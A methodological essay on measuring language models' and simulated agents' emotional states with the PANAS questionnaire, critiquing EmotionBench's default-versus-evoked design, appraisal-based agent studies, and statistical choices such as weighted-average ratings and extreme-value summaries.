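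The errors don't change the point of the example. NA for the empty park is still higher with context, by 5 points instead of the printed 4. The changes from the third picture to the empty park stay the same, at +2 with context and −4 without. But an error of this size would matter in the paper's main results, where NA rises by an average of only 1.6 points for agents with context. The averages don't show whether those totals have the same problem. Any such errors would mostly cancel out if the baseline scores are too low by the same amount.

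Recalculating the totals from the stored ratings would have caught all four errors. Checking that every total lies between 10 and 50 would have caught only the total of 9.

Asking the model for PA and NA directly is a different measurement from summing its item ratings. When Lin's models answered with digits, 8 of the 11 rated depression higher, relative to people's own questionnaire scores, when their symptom ratings were summed than when they gave a single overall rating. The two methods ranked people about equally well. A direct PA rating also leaves no item answers to check.

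### All twenty words or one at a time

People fill in the PANAS as a single list, so giving a model the whole list at once is closest to how people take it. It also requires fewer prompts. Regan and colleagues had 428 stories of five parts each and two versions of the agent. Running every story in full takes 4,280 prompts with the whole list, or 85,600 if each word gets its own prompt.

The disadvantage is that the model sees its earlier answers as it writes the later ones. After giving "scared" a 4, it may give "afraid" a 4 to be consistent, without going back to the story. This makes the ten items agree with one another more than they otherwise would, so a high Cronbach's alpha is weaker evidence that the scale is reliable.

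Asking about each word in a fresh context removes that influence. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) used this approach with eight open models, which rated from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were. Each question went to the model separately, and neither the question nor the answer stayed in the conversation. An agent study should also keep the PANAS out of the agent's memory, whichever format it uses.

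No study seems to have directly compared the two formats for the PANAS. For most studies, a reasonable default is to present the full list, then repeat a sample of the situations one word at a time. If the two formats give different totals, the researcher should use one format throughout and give little weight to comparisons with human norms.

### Original words or new ones

The PANAS is almost certainly in language models' training data, and recognising the test may change a model's answers. Some researchers paraphrase questionnaire items for this reason. Huang and colleagues kept the original wording because psychologists had validated it, and a paraphrase could be less valid and reliable.

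Paraphrasing changes how models answer. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote personality and values questionnaires to make it less obvious what each item measured. The models' answers to items about the same trait then became less consistent, so some of the original consistency seems to have come from the models recognising the topic.

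Disguising the items won't work for the PANAS, because each item is the name of a feeling. Replacing "scared" with "frightened" creates a new item with no factor loading or norms, so the original twenty words are the better choice for the main results.

It does make sense, though, to try several versions of the sentences around the words. In Lin's study, setups whose ratings agreed more across wordings also tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.71). Agreement is more useful for spotting fragile setups than for finding the best one, since choosing the most stable setup did no better than a sensible default. Song and colleagues also presented the answer scale both from low to high and from high to low and averaged the results, which is easy to copy.

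### One digit or a weighted average

Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then picks one. In greedy decoding it takes the most probable token, and in sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the researcher has access to the probabilities, there is another option, which is to average the five digits and weight each by its probability p:

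rating = [1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)] / [p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)]

The division is needed because some of the probability may go to tokens other than the five digits. Here is how it works for "nervous" before and after some mildly worrying news:

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Greedy digit | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | .80 | .15 | .05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
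| After | .45 | .35 | .15 | .05 | 0 | 1 | 1.80 |

If all ten negative words behaved like this, greedy decoding would give an NA of 10 both times, but the weighted NA would rise from 12.5 to 18.

The evidence mostly favours the weighted average. Martorell and Bianchi compared it with greedy and sampled digits on 32,000 answers. Greedy digits clustered on a few values, while weighted averages were about as spread out as sampled digits. The weighted average also correlated most strongly with a probe of the model's activations at the moment of answering. For happiness, the correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the greedy digit and 0.31 for the sampled one.

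*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the average beat the most probable answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. The models were judging text quality, so this is only indirect evidence about emotion ratings. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) describes a similar gain in scoring companies' climate disclosures, using probabilities from OpenAI's API.

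The weighted average can't reach the minimum NA score of 10 unless the model puts all its probability on 1 for every negative word, so its baseline is higher than that of greedy decoding. If a researcher switches methods halfway through a study, the model's mood will appear to change when it hasn't. An average of 3 can also come from a model that is split between 1 and 5, perhaps because the story is ambiguous about whether Marta was insured. When the model rates all twenty words in one reply, the probabilities for the twelfth word depend on the eleven ratings it has already written.

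The probabilities also help check whether the model is following the answer format. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the digits received 99.9% of the probability on average and at least 72% in every answer. If the digits receive only 10%, the model was probably about to write something else, such as a refusal, and the weighted average means little.

When a service doesn't reveal the probabilities, the researcher can sample the same form repeatedly at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and average the digits. With ten samples, the average for "nervous" after the news would have a standard error of about 0.28. Repeating a form at temperature 0 doesn't estimate this average, because the model then picks the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). Huang and colleagues ran each situation ten times at temperature 0 with a different word order each time,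 so the spread in their scores mostly reflects the order of the words.

### Numbers only or reasons first

Asking for reasons first can bias the ratings toward whatever the model happens to write, though it might also lead to more careful ratings. Once the model has written "Marta is devastated", it tends to give ratings that fit that sentence, even if it could just as easily have written that she was numb. Wang and colleagues found that a brief explanation before the score made the probabilities cluster more tightly around one answer, which removes much of the information that the weighted average uses.

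In tests of scoring with the weighted average, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. When scoring each text separately, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose the better of two texts 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, at 88.0% without an explanation and 87.4% with one. These are older models, and judging text is different from working out how a character feels, so the results don't establish that reasoning always harms PANAS ratings.

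Asking for numbers only is still a good default because it uses fewer tokens and keeps the probabilities informative. Asking for explanations on a small sample of forms can reveal that the model misread the story or used a fact that Marta doesn't know. Some newer models reason before every reply, and for these the researcher should keep the reasoning setting the same for every form and report it.

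### What to log and report

Compressing a model or running it with different software can change its answers. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B as a compressed 4-bit file with a different software library, a median of 21% of the screening decisions changed. The model's name alone is therefore not enough information to repeat the work.

For every form, the program should save:

- the complete prompt, including the situation text and any system message (standing instructions that come before the user's text)
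- the order of the twenty words
- the model's raw reply, including refusals and failed attempts
- the twenty ratings, and the digit probabilities if available
- PA and NA, calculated from those ratings
- the date, the model version, any compression, the software, the temperature and the reasoning setting

The published report should include:

- the prompt in full, with the respondent and time frame stated
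- whether the model rated all the words at once or one at a time
- whether each rating is a greedy digit, a sampled digit or a weighted average
- the number of runs per situation, what varied between them and how much the scores spread
- the number of refusals and incomplete forms for each type of situation, and the rule for handling them
- whether the questionnaire or its answers stayed in the agent's memory
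- average ratings for each of the twenty words, with the individual forms available for others to add up

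## Measuring a baseline and the change after a situation

An NA score of 26 could be a strong reaction from an agent that usually scores 12, or no reaction from one that always scores about 26. Researchers therefore often give a model the PANAS twice, first with no situation in the prompt (the default score) and then with one (the evoked score), and report the difference. This method has led to some odd conclusions, mostly because models' default scores can be very different from people's.

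### The EmotionBench procedure

EmotionBench is the main test of this kind, and later teams have borrowed its method. In the final version of the work, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, compared seven models with 1,266 people. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model fills in the PANAS with no situation in the prompt.
2. A separate prompt tells the model to imagine that it is the protagonist of a situation, such as a boy kicking a ball at it on purpose while everybody laughs.
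3. The model fills in the PANAS for that situation.

The situations come from 18 psychology papers that had used them to upset people. Huang and colleagues sorted them into 36 kinds, or "factors", under eight negative emotions: anger, anxiety, depression, frustration, jealousy, guilt, fear and embarrassment. The factors under depression include the death of a loved one, social isolation and winter. The team ran each situation ten times at temperature 0 and called a change significant if a t-test gave a p-value below 0.01.

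The main results come from only 175 of the 428 situations. The human study used five situations per factor, except for two jealousy factors, which had two and three. The models got the same situations, and their printed averages are consistent only with these counts.

The team recruited people online who were native English speakers without an ongoing mental illness. They filled in the PANAS, imagined a situation, and then filled in the questionnaire again. At least seven people answered for each situation, so the result for a typical factor is based on about 35 people.

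The table below gives the default scores and the average changes. The paper does not report the evoked scores, but each one is the default plus the change.

| | Default PA | Change | Evoked PA | Default NA | Change | Evoked NA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 47.7 | −21.5 | 26.2 | 25.9 | +11.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.2 | −15.4 | 23.8 | 26.3 | +0.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | −27.6 | 22.2 | 10.0 | +22.2 | 32.2 |
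| Llama 2 7B | 43.0 | −4.1 | 38.9 | 34.2 | +3.3 | 37.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.0 | −7.8 | 33.2 | 22.7 | +7.0 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2 | −24.7 | 23.5 | 33.0 | +3.5 | 36.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.9 | −10.8 | 21.1 | 10.0 | +19.3 | 29.3 |
| People | 28.0 | −5.1 | 22.9 | 13.6 | +10.4 | 24.0 |

People's default scores are close to the "right now" norms of 29.7 and 14.8, which suggests that the online sample was fairly typical. The models' default scores don't resemble people's or one another's.

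The paper's human averages for individual emotions are wrong because each repeats the value for the first factor in its group. For example, the depression row shows an NA change of +10.1, which is the figure for failing at an important goal. The six depression factors average +11.9. The overall human averages are correct.

### Why changes can mislead

Huang and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo shows no increase in negative emotion on average. Its NA hardly rose because it was already 26.3 with no situation. Its evoked NA was 26.5, slightly higher than the 24.0 that people reported, so the small change doesn't show that the model is unresponsive to upsetting situations.

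If D is the default score and E the evoked score, the gap between a model's change and people's change splits into two parts:

change(model) − change(people) = [E(model) − E(people)] − [D(model) − D(people)]

For GPT-3.5 Turbo's NA, this is

0.2 − 10.4 = (26.5 − 24.0) − (26.3 − 13.6) = 2.5 − 12.7 = −10.2.

The evoked scores would have made GPT-3.5 Turbo look a little more responsive than people. The difference in defaults makes it look almost inert.

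GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores did depend on the situations. Its PA fell by 15.4 points, and its evoked NA varied from 14.7 for situations about overpaying for something to 35.6 for chronic stress. A model whose answers didn't depend on the situations would also have an average NA of about 26 both times, and could land near the human level by luck, but its scores would not show these differences.

Comparing factors also avoids the problem with the default, because subtracting the same number from every evoked score doesn't change a correlation. Across the 36 factors, the published NA changes correlate with people's at about .53 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and .55 for GPT-4. Both models' scores therefore reflected which situations upset people more about equally well, though the average change was 0.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22.2 for GPT-4.

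PA has the opposite problem. GPT-4 ended at 22.2, close to the human average of 22.9, but its fall of 27.6 points makes it look far more reactive than people, who fell by 5.1. People started at an average of 28.0, so their average could fall by at most 18 points before everyone reached the minimum score of 10.

A small change in scores can still mean a weak response. Llama 2 7B's scores barely changed on either scale, and its evoked PA of 38.9 was far above the human level. Huang and colleagues report that the model had trouble following the PANAS instructions.

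Their fine-tuning experiment shows how much a default can matter. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B further on 866 of the human responses, then tested them against the other 400. The results for NA were:

| | Default NA | Evoked NA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 14.2 | 25.9 | +11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 before training | 25.9 | 24.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 after training | 10.6 | 25.2 | +14.6 |
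| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 33.0 | 36.5 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 10.3 | 15.0 | +4.7 |

Training moved GPT-3.5's evoked score by only 0.4 points. The change from default to evoked score differed after training almost entirely because the default moved, so looking only at that change would wrongly suggest that the model had gained an emotional response it previously lacked. Llama's default and evoked scores both fell by more than 20 points, which the change between them hardly shows. Huang and colleagues single out Llama as a success because its default score came closer to the human one. Its evoked score came no closer, going from 10.6 points above the human score before training to 10.9 points below it afterwards.

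### When the default is at the limit of the scale

GPT-4's default PA of 49.8 is almost the maximum of 50, and its default NA of 10.0 is the minimum. With no situation in the prompt, it gave 1 to every negative word on every form. If Marta the shopkeeper started with these scores and then won the lottery, her PA could rise by at most 0.2 points and her NA couldn't fall at all. This limit is called a ceiling effect at the top of a scale and a floor effect at the bottom.

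A default that never varies also makes significance tests too easy to pass. If every default NA score is exactly 10, a consistent rise of half a point can be statistically significant, so a low p-value is very little evidence that the response is large.

Mixtral had a floor effect on NA, and its default PA scores varied widely. They averaged 31.9 with a standard deviation of 13.5, even at temperature 0. With ten runs, the standard error of that average would be about 4.3 points, which affects every PA change for Mixtral because all are measured from the same default. The model could have scored high on PA on some forms and answered 1 to every item on others, in which case hardly any form would have a score near the average. A researcher should plot the individual default scores before calculating changes from their average.

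Floors can also affect the scores for single words. In *PanicToCalm*, the score for "hostile" may have hardly changed because the simulated clients started at 1, the lowest possible score. Lee and colleagues also found little or no improvement in "alert", perhaps because somebody having a panic attack is already very alert.

### The jealousy result

EmotionBench claims that language models don't feel jealous when somebody else gets a better deal. In its example, you pay $1,150 for a laptop and then an acquaintance tells you they bought the same one for $650. People's negative affect (NA) rises, but Huang and colleagues write that all the models reported lower negative emotion, which they interpret as pleasure at another person's good fortune.

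Their own detailed results don't support this:

| | Default NA | Change | Evoked NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 25.9 | −9.7 | 16.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3 | −11.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 | 10.0 | +8.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2 | −1.9 (not significant) | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 22.7 | −10.4 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0 | −22.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 10.0 | +9.0 | 19.0 |
| People | 13.6 | +6.9 | 20.5 |

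Negative affect (NA) rose more for GPT-4 and Mixtral than it did for people. These are the two models with a default NA of 10, the lowest possible score, so their scores could not fall. Most of the models with high defaults dropped towards a level that would be ordinary for a minor annoyance. The direction of the change therefore depends heavily on the default.

The evoked scores support a more modest conclusion, that every model except Llama 2 7B rated the situation as somewhat less upsetting than people did. The scores show no sign of pleasure, because PA didn't rise significantly for any model and fell significantly for four of them. The factor has only two situations, both about bargains, so this conclusion doesn't extend to envy in general.

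### Testing with good situations

Since every EmotionBench situation is unpleasant, a model could do well by giving negative answers regardless of the situation. To check for this, Huang and colleagues rewrote one situation per factor to be positive or neutral. For example, they changed "You cannot keep your promises to your children" to a situation in which a parent keeps every promise. GPT-3.5 Turbo's PA averaged 14.3 points higher after the rewritten situations than after the unpleasant ones, and its NA averaged 10.4 points lower. So the model distinguished good situations from bad ones, even on the NA scale, where its average change had been close to zero.

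Adding the differences from the control to the average evoked scores gives a PA of about 38 and an NA of about 16 for the good situations, though this is approximate because the control used one situation per factor. GPT-3.5 Turbo's default scores were 39.2 for PA and 26.3 for NA. With no situation, then, its PA was about as high as after a good situation and its NA about as high as after a bad one, which is hard to reconcile with a neutral default.

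The team ran this control only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rewriting the situations would be just as useful with GPT-4, but its scores after good situations would have to be compared with its scores after bad ones, because its default scores leave no room for improvement.

### What a default means for a model in no situation

People who fill in the PANAS before an experiment are already in some mood, perhaps because they slept badly or are looking forward to lunch. A language model with an empty prompt has no earlier events to react to. Its default score describes how it answers the questionnaire without any other context, which training strongly influences.

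The default and evoked prompts in EmotionBench also ask about different respondents. The default prompt asks the model about itself, while the evoked prompt asks it to answer as the protagonist of a story. In the terms used for choosing a design, the first is a self-rating and the second is a character rating. Let S be the self-rating, C₀ the rating for a character on an ordinary day and C₁ the rating for that character after the event. The reported change is then

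C₁ − S = (C₁ − C₀) + (C₀ − S).

Only the first bracket is the effect of the event. The second is the effect of switching from the model to a character, which can be large. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, asked 41 models about distress and other experiences, first as themselves and then as a typical person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models that reported the fewest such experiences averaged .19 on the distress items as themselves and .47 as a person, though nothing bad had happened to that person. If NA behaved the same way, the switch alone would add about 11 points, which is more than the average human reaction to EmotionBench's situations. The questions weren't PANAS items, so this is only a rough guide to the possible size. The quarter that reported the most such experiences hardly changed, from .54 to .58, so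 the error would also differ between models.

Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, and traced part of the models' self-descriptions to this stage. Scores on a 0-to-1 scale that includes positive affect, warmth and a sense of meaning rose in 62 of the models, by an average of .20. A high default PA may therefore reflect how developers trained the assistant to sound.

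For an agent, the better baseline is usually an ordinary situation with the same character. The baseline prompt could describe Marta opening her shop, serving a few customers and going home on a day before the fire. It should have the same length, format and time frame as the prompt about the fire. Several ordinary days are better than one, since a model might interpret a single quiet day as a sign that the business is failing. Default scores, collected without describing any situation, are still useful if the study is about how the model describes itself.

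*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) shows why neutral text is a useful control. The researchers gave a late-2023 version of GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The model scored 30.8 with no added text, 67.8 on average after accounts of traumatic experiences, and 44.4 on average when a relaxation exercise followed the trauma. In a control experiment, neutral text produced less anxiety than any of the traumatic accounts. When it followed one of those accounts, it reduced anxiety less than the relaxation exercises did. Merely adding text therefore doesn't explain the main effects.

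### When to report levels and when to report changes

Levels are the right choice for comparing a model with people, or one model with another, after the same situation. The evoked score measures how upset the model rates Marta as being, and it doesn't depend on how the model answers an empty prompt. It can still reflect general answering habits, such as rating everything high.

Changes from baseline work well for comparing situations within one model, as long as the model version, prompt and baseline stay the same. Researchers also need them to tell whether an event affected an agent. For this, the baseline score must come from the same character and must not be at the limit of the scale.

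It's safest to publish both the baseline and the evoked score, because readers can calculate the change from them but can't recover them from the change alone. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) reports both for simulated people who seek help after a diagnosis. Their average rating per positive word was between 1.21 and 1.33 before they talked to an AI adviser, and between 1.41 and 1.63 afterwards. PA therefore began near its minimum. An adviser who made things worse could have lowered the total score by only 2 or 3 points, so the increases for all four advisers are less impressive than they seem. The paper treats PA as descriptive and doesn't count its rise as evidence that the advice worked.

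By contrast, *CCDWIKI* (2026) reports only average changes for simulated counselling clients. Its table defines these changes as "after" minus "before", and the values for negative affect are positive. This would mean that clients' negative affect rose after counselling with every model shown, but the signs may follow another convention. The average scores before and after counselling would show which reading is correct.

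#### Correlations with a change score

Default scores and changes are partly correlated by construction, because the change is the evoked score (E) minus the default score (D). If D and E are uncorrelated and have equal variance, D and E − D correlate at −1/√2, or about −.71. Among the seven EmotionBench models, default NA and the change in NA correlate at −.89. This correlation shouldn't be taken as evidence that a calm default makes a model more sensitive. Plisiecki and colleagues give a similar warning about their own difference scores and base their claim on the score levels.

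#### How large a change should count

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of models' emotional intelligence, sorted 200 conversations by how the PANAS scores changed, with 5 points as the threshold for a meaningful shift. By that rule, 78 were stable. The threshold is convenient, but a person's score can move that much through measurement error. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, the standard error of a difference between two forms is

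SD × √[2(1 − alpha)].

Based on the "right now" norms, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 3.7 points for PA and 3.0 for NA. With errors of this size, PA scores would shift by 5 or more points in about 18% of people whose mood hadn't changed, and NA scores in about 9%. For a model, the researcher should estimate this error from repeated runs rather than use the human figures.

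Percentages aren't useful for describing the change, because neither questionnaire's scores start at zero. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe the rise in anxiety from 30.8 to 67.8 as over 100%. But the lowest possible score is 20, so anxiety went from 10.8 to 47.8 points above the minimum, which is more than four times as high. Similarly, an NA score that goes from 10, the lowest possible, to 20 hasn't meaningfully doubled.

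### Results for newer models

The models tested in EmotionBench are outdated, so their scores shouldn't serve as estimates for current systems. No published study seems to give numerical default and evoked PANAS scores for the leading models of late 2026, and some recent work still uses the older models. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of agents, reproduced EmotionBench's PANAS test with GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 0. This usefully checks whether the software gives the same results as the original code, but it provides no data on newer models.

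The closest thing to an update is *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, December 2025), which tested 22 models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families with the PANAS and eight other questionnaires. It measured each baseline three times. The PANAS results appear only in charts, so we can't compare exact values with EmotionBench's. Xu and colleagues describe the GPT models as calm and stable, and Grok as more aggressive and variable, but these descriptions combine all nine questionnaires, and three repeats are few for judging stability.

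Xu and colleagues also gave models a series of sad news stories. Negative affect generally rose at first and positive affect fell, so newer models' scores still move in the expected directions. Depression scores also rose, while aggression and fear of negative evaluation changed little. The researchers interpret this as a change in mood while character remains stable.

In EmotionBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on eight other questionnaires also stayed about the same after upsetting situations, except for depression. Huang and colleagues saw this as a failure to connect the situation with the items, but the wording of the items may explain much of it. For example, one aggression item is about sometimes being unable to control an urge to hit people. An argumentative classmate might make somebody angry right now, but that shouldn't change their answer to this item. The PANAS with a "right now"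 instruction is better suited to measuring a reaction.

Newer models appear in counselling studies, but the scores there describe simulated clients. For example, the *CCDWIKI* results for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro describe the clients those models counselled. In *DMT-CBT*, Liu and colleagues took the baseline from the client's profile and had GPT-5-chat infer the client's mood after each session. Neither set of scores shows what the models themselves would answer by default.

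*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) uses a judge instead of the PANAS to score how much frustration models express when users repeatedly reject their answers or otherwise provoke them. More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Google's 27B Gemma model reached the threshold for high negative emotion, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The paper notes that some negative emotion may be appropriate under such treatment, so the ideal frustration score isn't necessarily zero. Likewise, the lowest possible NA score, 10, isn't necessarily the best.

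In one set of those conversations, which used realistic user requests, no model reached the threshold before the third turn. A test that collects a rating after a single situation could miss such a reaction.

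## Following an agent through a series of events

A researcher can continue Marta's story after the fire. The insurance inspector visits, the neighbours collect money for her, and a few months later she reopens. By giving the agent the PANAS after each event, the researcher can see whether Marta stays upset, recovers, or reacts to each event as though the earlier ones had never happened.

Regan and colleagues designed their study to follow agents' emotions through a series of events. Their method is a useful starting point, but their published averages show very little about how those emotions changed.

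### From a new event to a PANAS score

Regan and colleagues based their agent on appraisal theory, a psychological account in which an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event as well as on the event itself. Their example is an empty park. Somebody might find it peaceful, but somebody who has watched people play football there every week may wonder where everyone has gone. A model that receives only a description of the empty park has no way to tell which reaction fits, so their agent compares each event with its memories:

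1. The agent receives a new event as a short text.
2. The program retrieves earlier memories, favouring recent, relevant and important ones.
3. A model summarises what usually happens in those memories. Regan and colleagues call this summary the "norm". In the park example, it says that the man seems to play there every week with other people around.
4. A model compares the new event with the norm and writes an interpretation.
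5. The program puts this interpretation into the PANAS prompt, and the scoring model rates the twenty words.
6. The program stores the event and its norm, so the event can shape later norms.

Besides the norm, appraisal theorists consider whether an event helps or harms a person's goals, who caused it, how certain it is and whether the person can cope. Regan and colleagues treat all of these as part of the norm, partly because a language model has no body to act or cope with. But a summary of what usually happens can only show that an event is unusual. A fire and a lottery win are both unusual for Marta, and the difference between them depends on what she wants. In one of the study's stories, about winter, the agent's PA fell sharply only at the scene where the narrator mentions preferring warm weather. Adding the character's goals to the summary would be an easy improvement.

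In the park example, the agents with and without context had similar scores after the third picture of football. After the picture of the empty park, the one with context scored 10 points higher on PA and 5 points higher on NA. The higher NA fits Regan and colleagues' expectation that context would bring out loneliness, but the higher PA doesn't.

If PA is roughly pleasantness plus arousal and NA is roughly arousal minus pleasantness, as on Barrett and Russell's map, these differences amount to 7.5 points more arousal and 2.5 points more pleasantness. Context seems to have made this agent more alert and, if anything, slightly happier. The interpretation it received suggested a change in the weather or in the man's routine and didn't mention loneliness, and "lonely" isn't one of the questionnaire's twenty words.

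### The experiment with five-scene stories

For the main experiment, GPT-4 turned each of EmotionBench's 428 upsetting situations into a first-person story with five scenes, with instructions to avoid emotional words so that any emotion would come from the agent's interpretation. One agent went through each story with the norm and the other without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the PANAS ratings after every scene.

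In the story that Regan and colleagues present as their first success, the narrator is in the living room with two brothers when a disagreement begins. One brother hits the narrator in the abdomen, the narrator hits back, and the brothers fight harder, with no parents there to stop them. Both agents had the same scores after the first scene, when there was nothing to remember. After the blow, the agent with the norm reacted much more negatively than the other. At the last scene, PA fell for the agent with the norm but rose sharply for the agent without it, a strange response to an ongoing fight.

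Context plausibly helped here, but the agent with the norm also received judgements about the events. The interpretation of the second scene described the fight as a "red flag" for the family, and the one for the last scene included a warning that repeated fights can harm the brothers' relationship and well-being. The scoring model received these judgements before it rated emotions. Testing a third agent that receives the earlier scenes word for word, but no interpretation, would show whether remembering the story is enough.

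It's also risky to draw conclusions from single stories. When Regan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the PANAS 50 times with no situation, its NA had a standard deviation of 2.5. If readings during the stories vary by the same amount, the difference between two single readings has a standard deviation of 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 points. The 428 stories have 1,712 scenes after the first. With one reading per agent per scene, about 80 of them would show an NA difference of 7 points or more from random variation alone. The paper discusses only four of the 428 plots in detail, two successes and two failures, chosen for being interesting.

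The stories were too short to test the retrieval step, because an agent with at most four memories can easily use them all. Longer histories are likely to be harder. If the program retrieves Marta's grand opening but not the fire, her norm will already be wrong when she is asked about her mood. In *MemEmo* (2026), a test of how well memory systems support emotional reasoning and tracking, current systems all scored below 45% overall.

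### Why the published averages mislead

Regan and colleagues summarise each story by its lowest PA and its highest NA, then compare the averages of these with the default scores, which are 42.3 for PA and 22.9 for NA:

| Emotion the situation should evoke | Lowest PA, with norm | Lowest PA, without | Highest NA, with norm | Highest NA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −19.2 | −21.2 | +2.7 | −0.1 |
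| Anxiety | −13.5 | −12.9 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Depression | −20.3 | −18.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Frustration | −19.9 | −21.5 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Jealousy | −17.3 | −20.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Guilt | −17.5 | −19.5 | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| Fear | −18.1 | −18.4 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Embarrassment | −16.4 | −17.2 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Overall | −18.0 | −18.7 | +1.6 | +0.3 |

They suggest that agents understand negative emotions better with context, since NA rose more. But the table compares an extreme with an average. The highest of five readings will usually be above the average, even if nothing has changed.

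For five independent readings from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest reading is

μ + 1.163σ.

With the default standard deviation of 2.5, that is about 2.9 points above the mean. So even if the stories had no effect on the agent, the "highest NA" column should show about +2.9. Likewise, the lowest PA should be about 2.2 points below the default, because the default PA has a standard deviation of 1.9.

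The effect grows with the number of readings, which would make longer stories look more upsetting:

| Readings per story | Expected rise in the highest NA with no emotional change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 4.7 |

The overall rises of 1.6 and 0.3 are both smaller than the expected rise of 2.9, and only guilt with the norm is clearly above it. If the assumptions hold, the average NA during the stories was lower than the default, by about 1.3 points with the norm and 2.6 without. The assumptions are only approximate, because errors that push all five readings of a story in the same direction would make the expected rise smaller, and real differences between scenes would make it larger. Either way, a rise of 1.6 in the highest of five readings isn't evidence that the agents became more distressed.

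Random variation can't explain the fall of about 18 points in PA, but the unusually high default might. The PA of the agent without context fell to 21 after the picture of an empty park, 21.3 points below the default. That is a larger fall than the average for the upsetting stories, even though nothing bad had happened in the park.

Comparing the two agents is safer, because both columns use the extreme of five readings, and the bias cancels if the two agents' scores vary equally. But the agent with the norm depends on two extra passages that a model writes afresh, and these could make its scores vary more. If the standard deviation of NA were 3.6 for that agent and 2.5 for the other, that alone would produce the whole 1.3-point difference in highest NA.

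But greater variability should also have made the lowest PA lower with the norm, and it was 0.7 points higher. So the agents with context scored slightly higher on both scales, as in the park. They may have been more aroused, or the longer and more interpretive prompt may have led GPT-3.5 Turbo to give higher ratings for everything.

The number of stories behind the averages is unclear. The table lists 1,750 observations, but 428 stories with five scenes each would give 2,140. EmotionBench's main test ran 175 situations ten times, which gives 1,750, and the counts for the individual emotions also fit that design. The averages may cover only those situations, or the column of counts may have come from the earlier study.

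#### No people rated the stories

Regan and colleagues had no human ratings of the five-scene stories, so they judged an agent's reaction by the emotion that the original situation was meant to evoke. This is a weak standard, because rewriting a situation in neutral language can remove the reason for the emotion. For example, the original winter situation describes "the emptiness you feel inside", but in the rewritten version the narrator fastens a coat and notices that the days are getting shorter. A person might feel fine after reading that, so it is hard to tell when the model has read a scene too favourably.

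For future work, they recommend giving people the PANAS after they have read each story. Ratings after every scene would be more informative, because the agents are also scored after every scene. To match the two agents, one group could read each scene on its own and another could read the story up to that point. If the groups' scores differ on a scene, context matters to people there, and the scores of the agent with the norm should differ from the other agent's in the same direction.

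### Summaries that show change over time

Suppose Marta's NA over five events is 12, 30, 14, 13 and 12, while another shopkeeper's is 12, 30, 29, 28 and 27. Both peak at 30, but Marta's NA falls back at the next event while the other shopkeeper's stays high. Their averages, 16.2 and 25.2, separate them, but the sequence of scores is more informative than either the peak or the average.

The main result should therefore be the average PA and NA at each scene, with an uncertainty interval. *SPASM* (2026), which studies whether simulated people stay in character during long conversations, has a format worth borrowing. It asks the agent the same questions at fixed turns, compares the answers with a baseline from before the conversation, and plots the average change at each turn with an uncertainty band. It also reports the area under the curve, which is larger for a lasting change than for a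 brief one.

*SPASM* measures change as the distance between two texts. A distance can't be negative, so random differences in wording add up instead of cancelling. To avoid this, changes in PANAS scores should keep their plus or minus signs.

To test whether the norm matters, the researcher should compare the two agents on the same story and the same scene. For scene t, the average difference over n stories is

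average differenceₜ = (1/n) × Σ (score with norm − score without norm).

Pairing the scores this way removes differences between stories, such as a fight being more upsetting than a snowy street. The standard error should come from the spread of the paired differences across stories. Treating all five scenes as independent observations would make the result look more certain than it is, since scenes from the same story tend to have similar scores.

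The first scene serves as a check because neither agent has any memories yet, so the average difference between their scores should be close to zero. The check works only if the researcher rates that scene separately for each agent. In the plots that Regan and colleagues discuss, both agents start with identical scores, which may come from a single reading.

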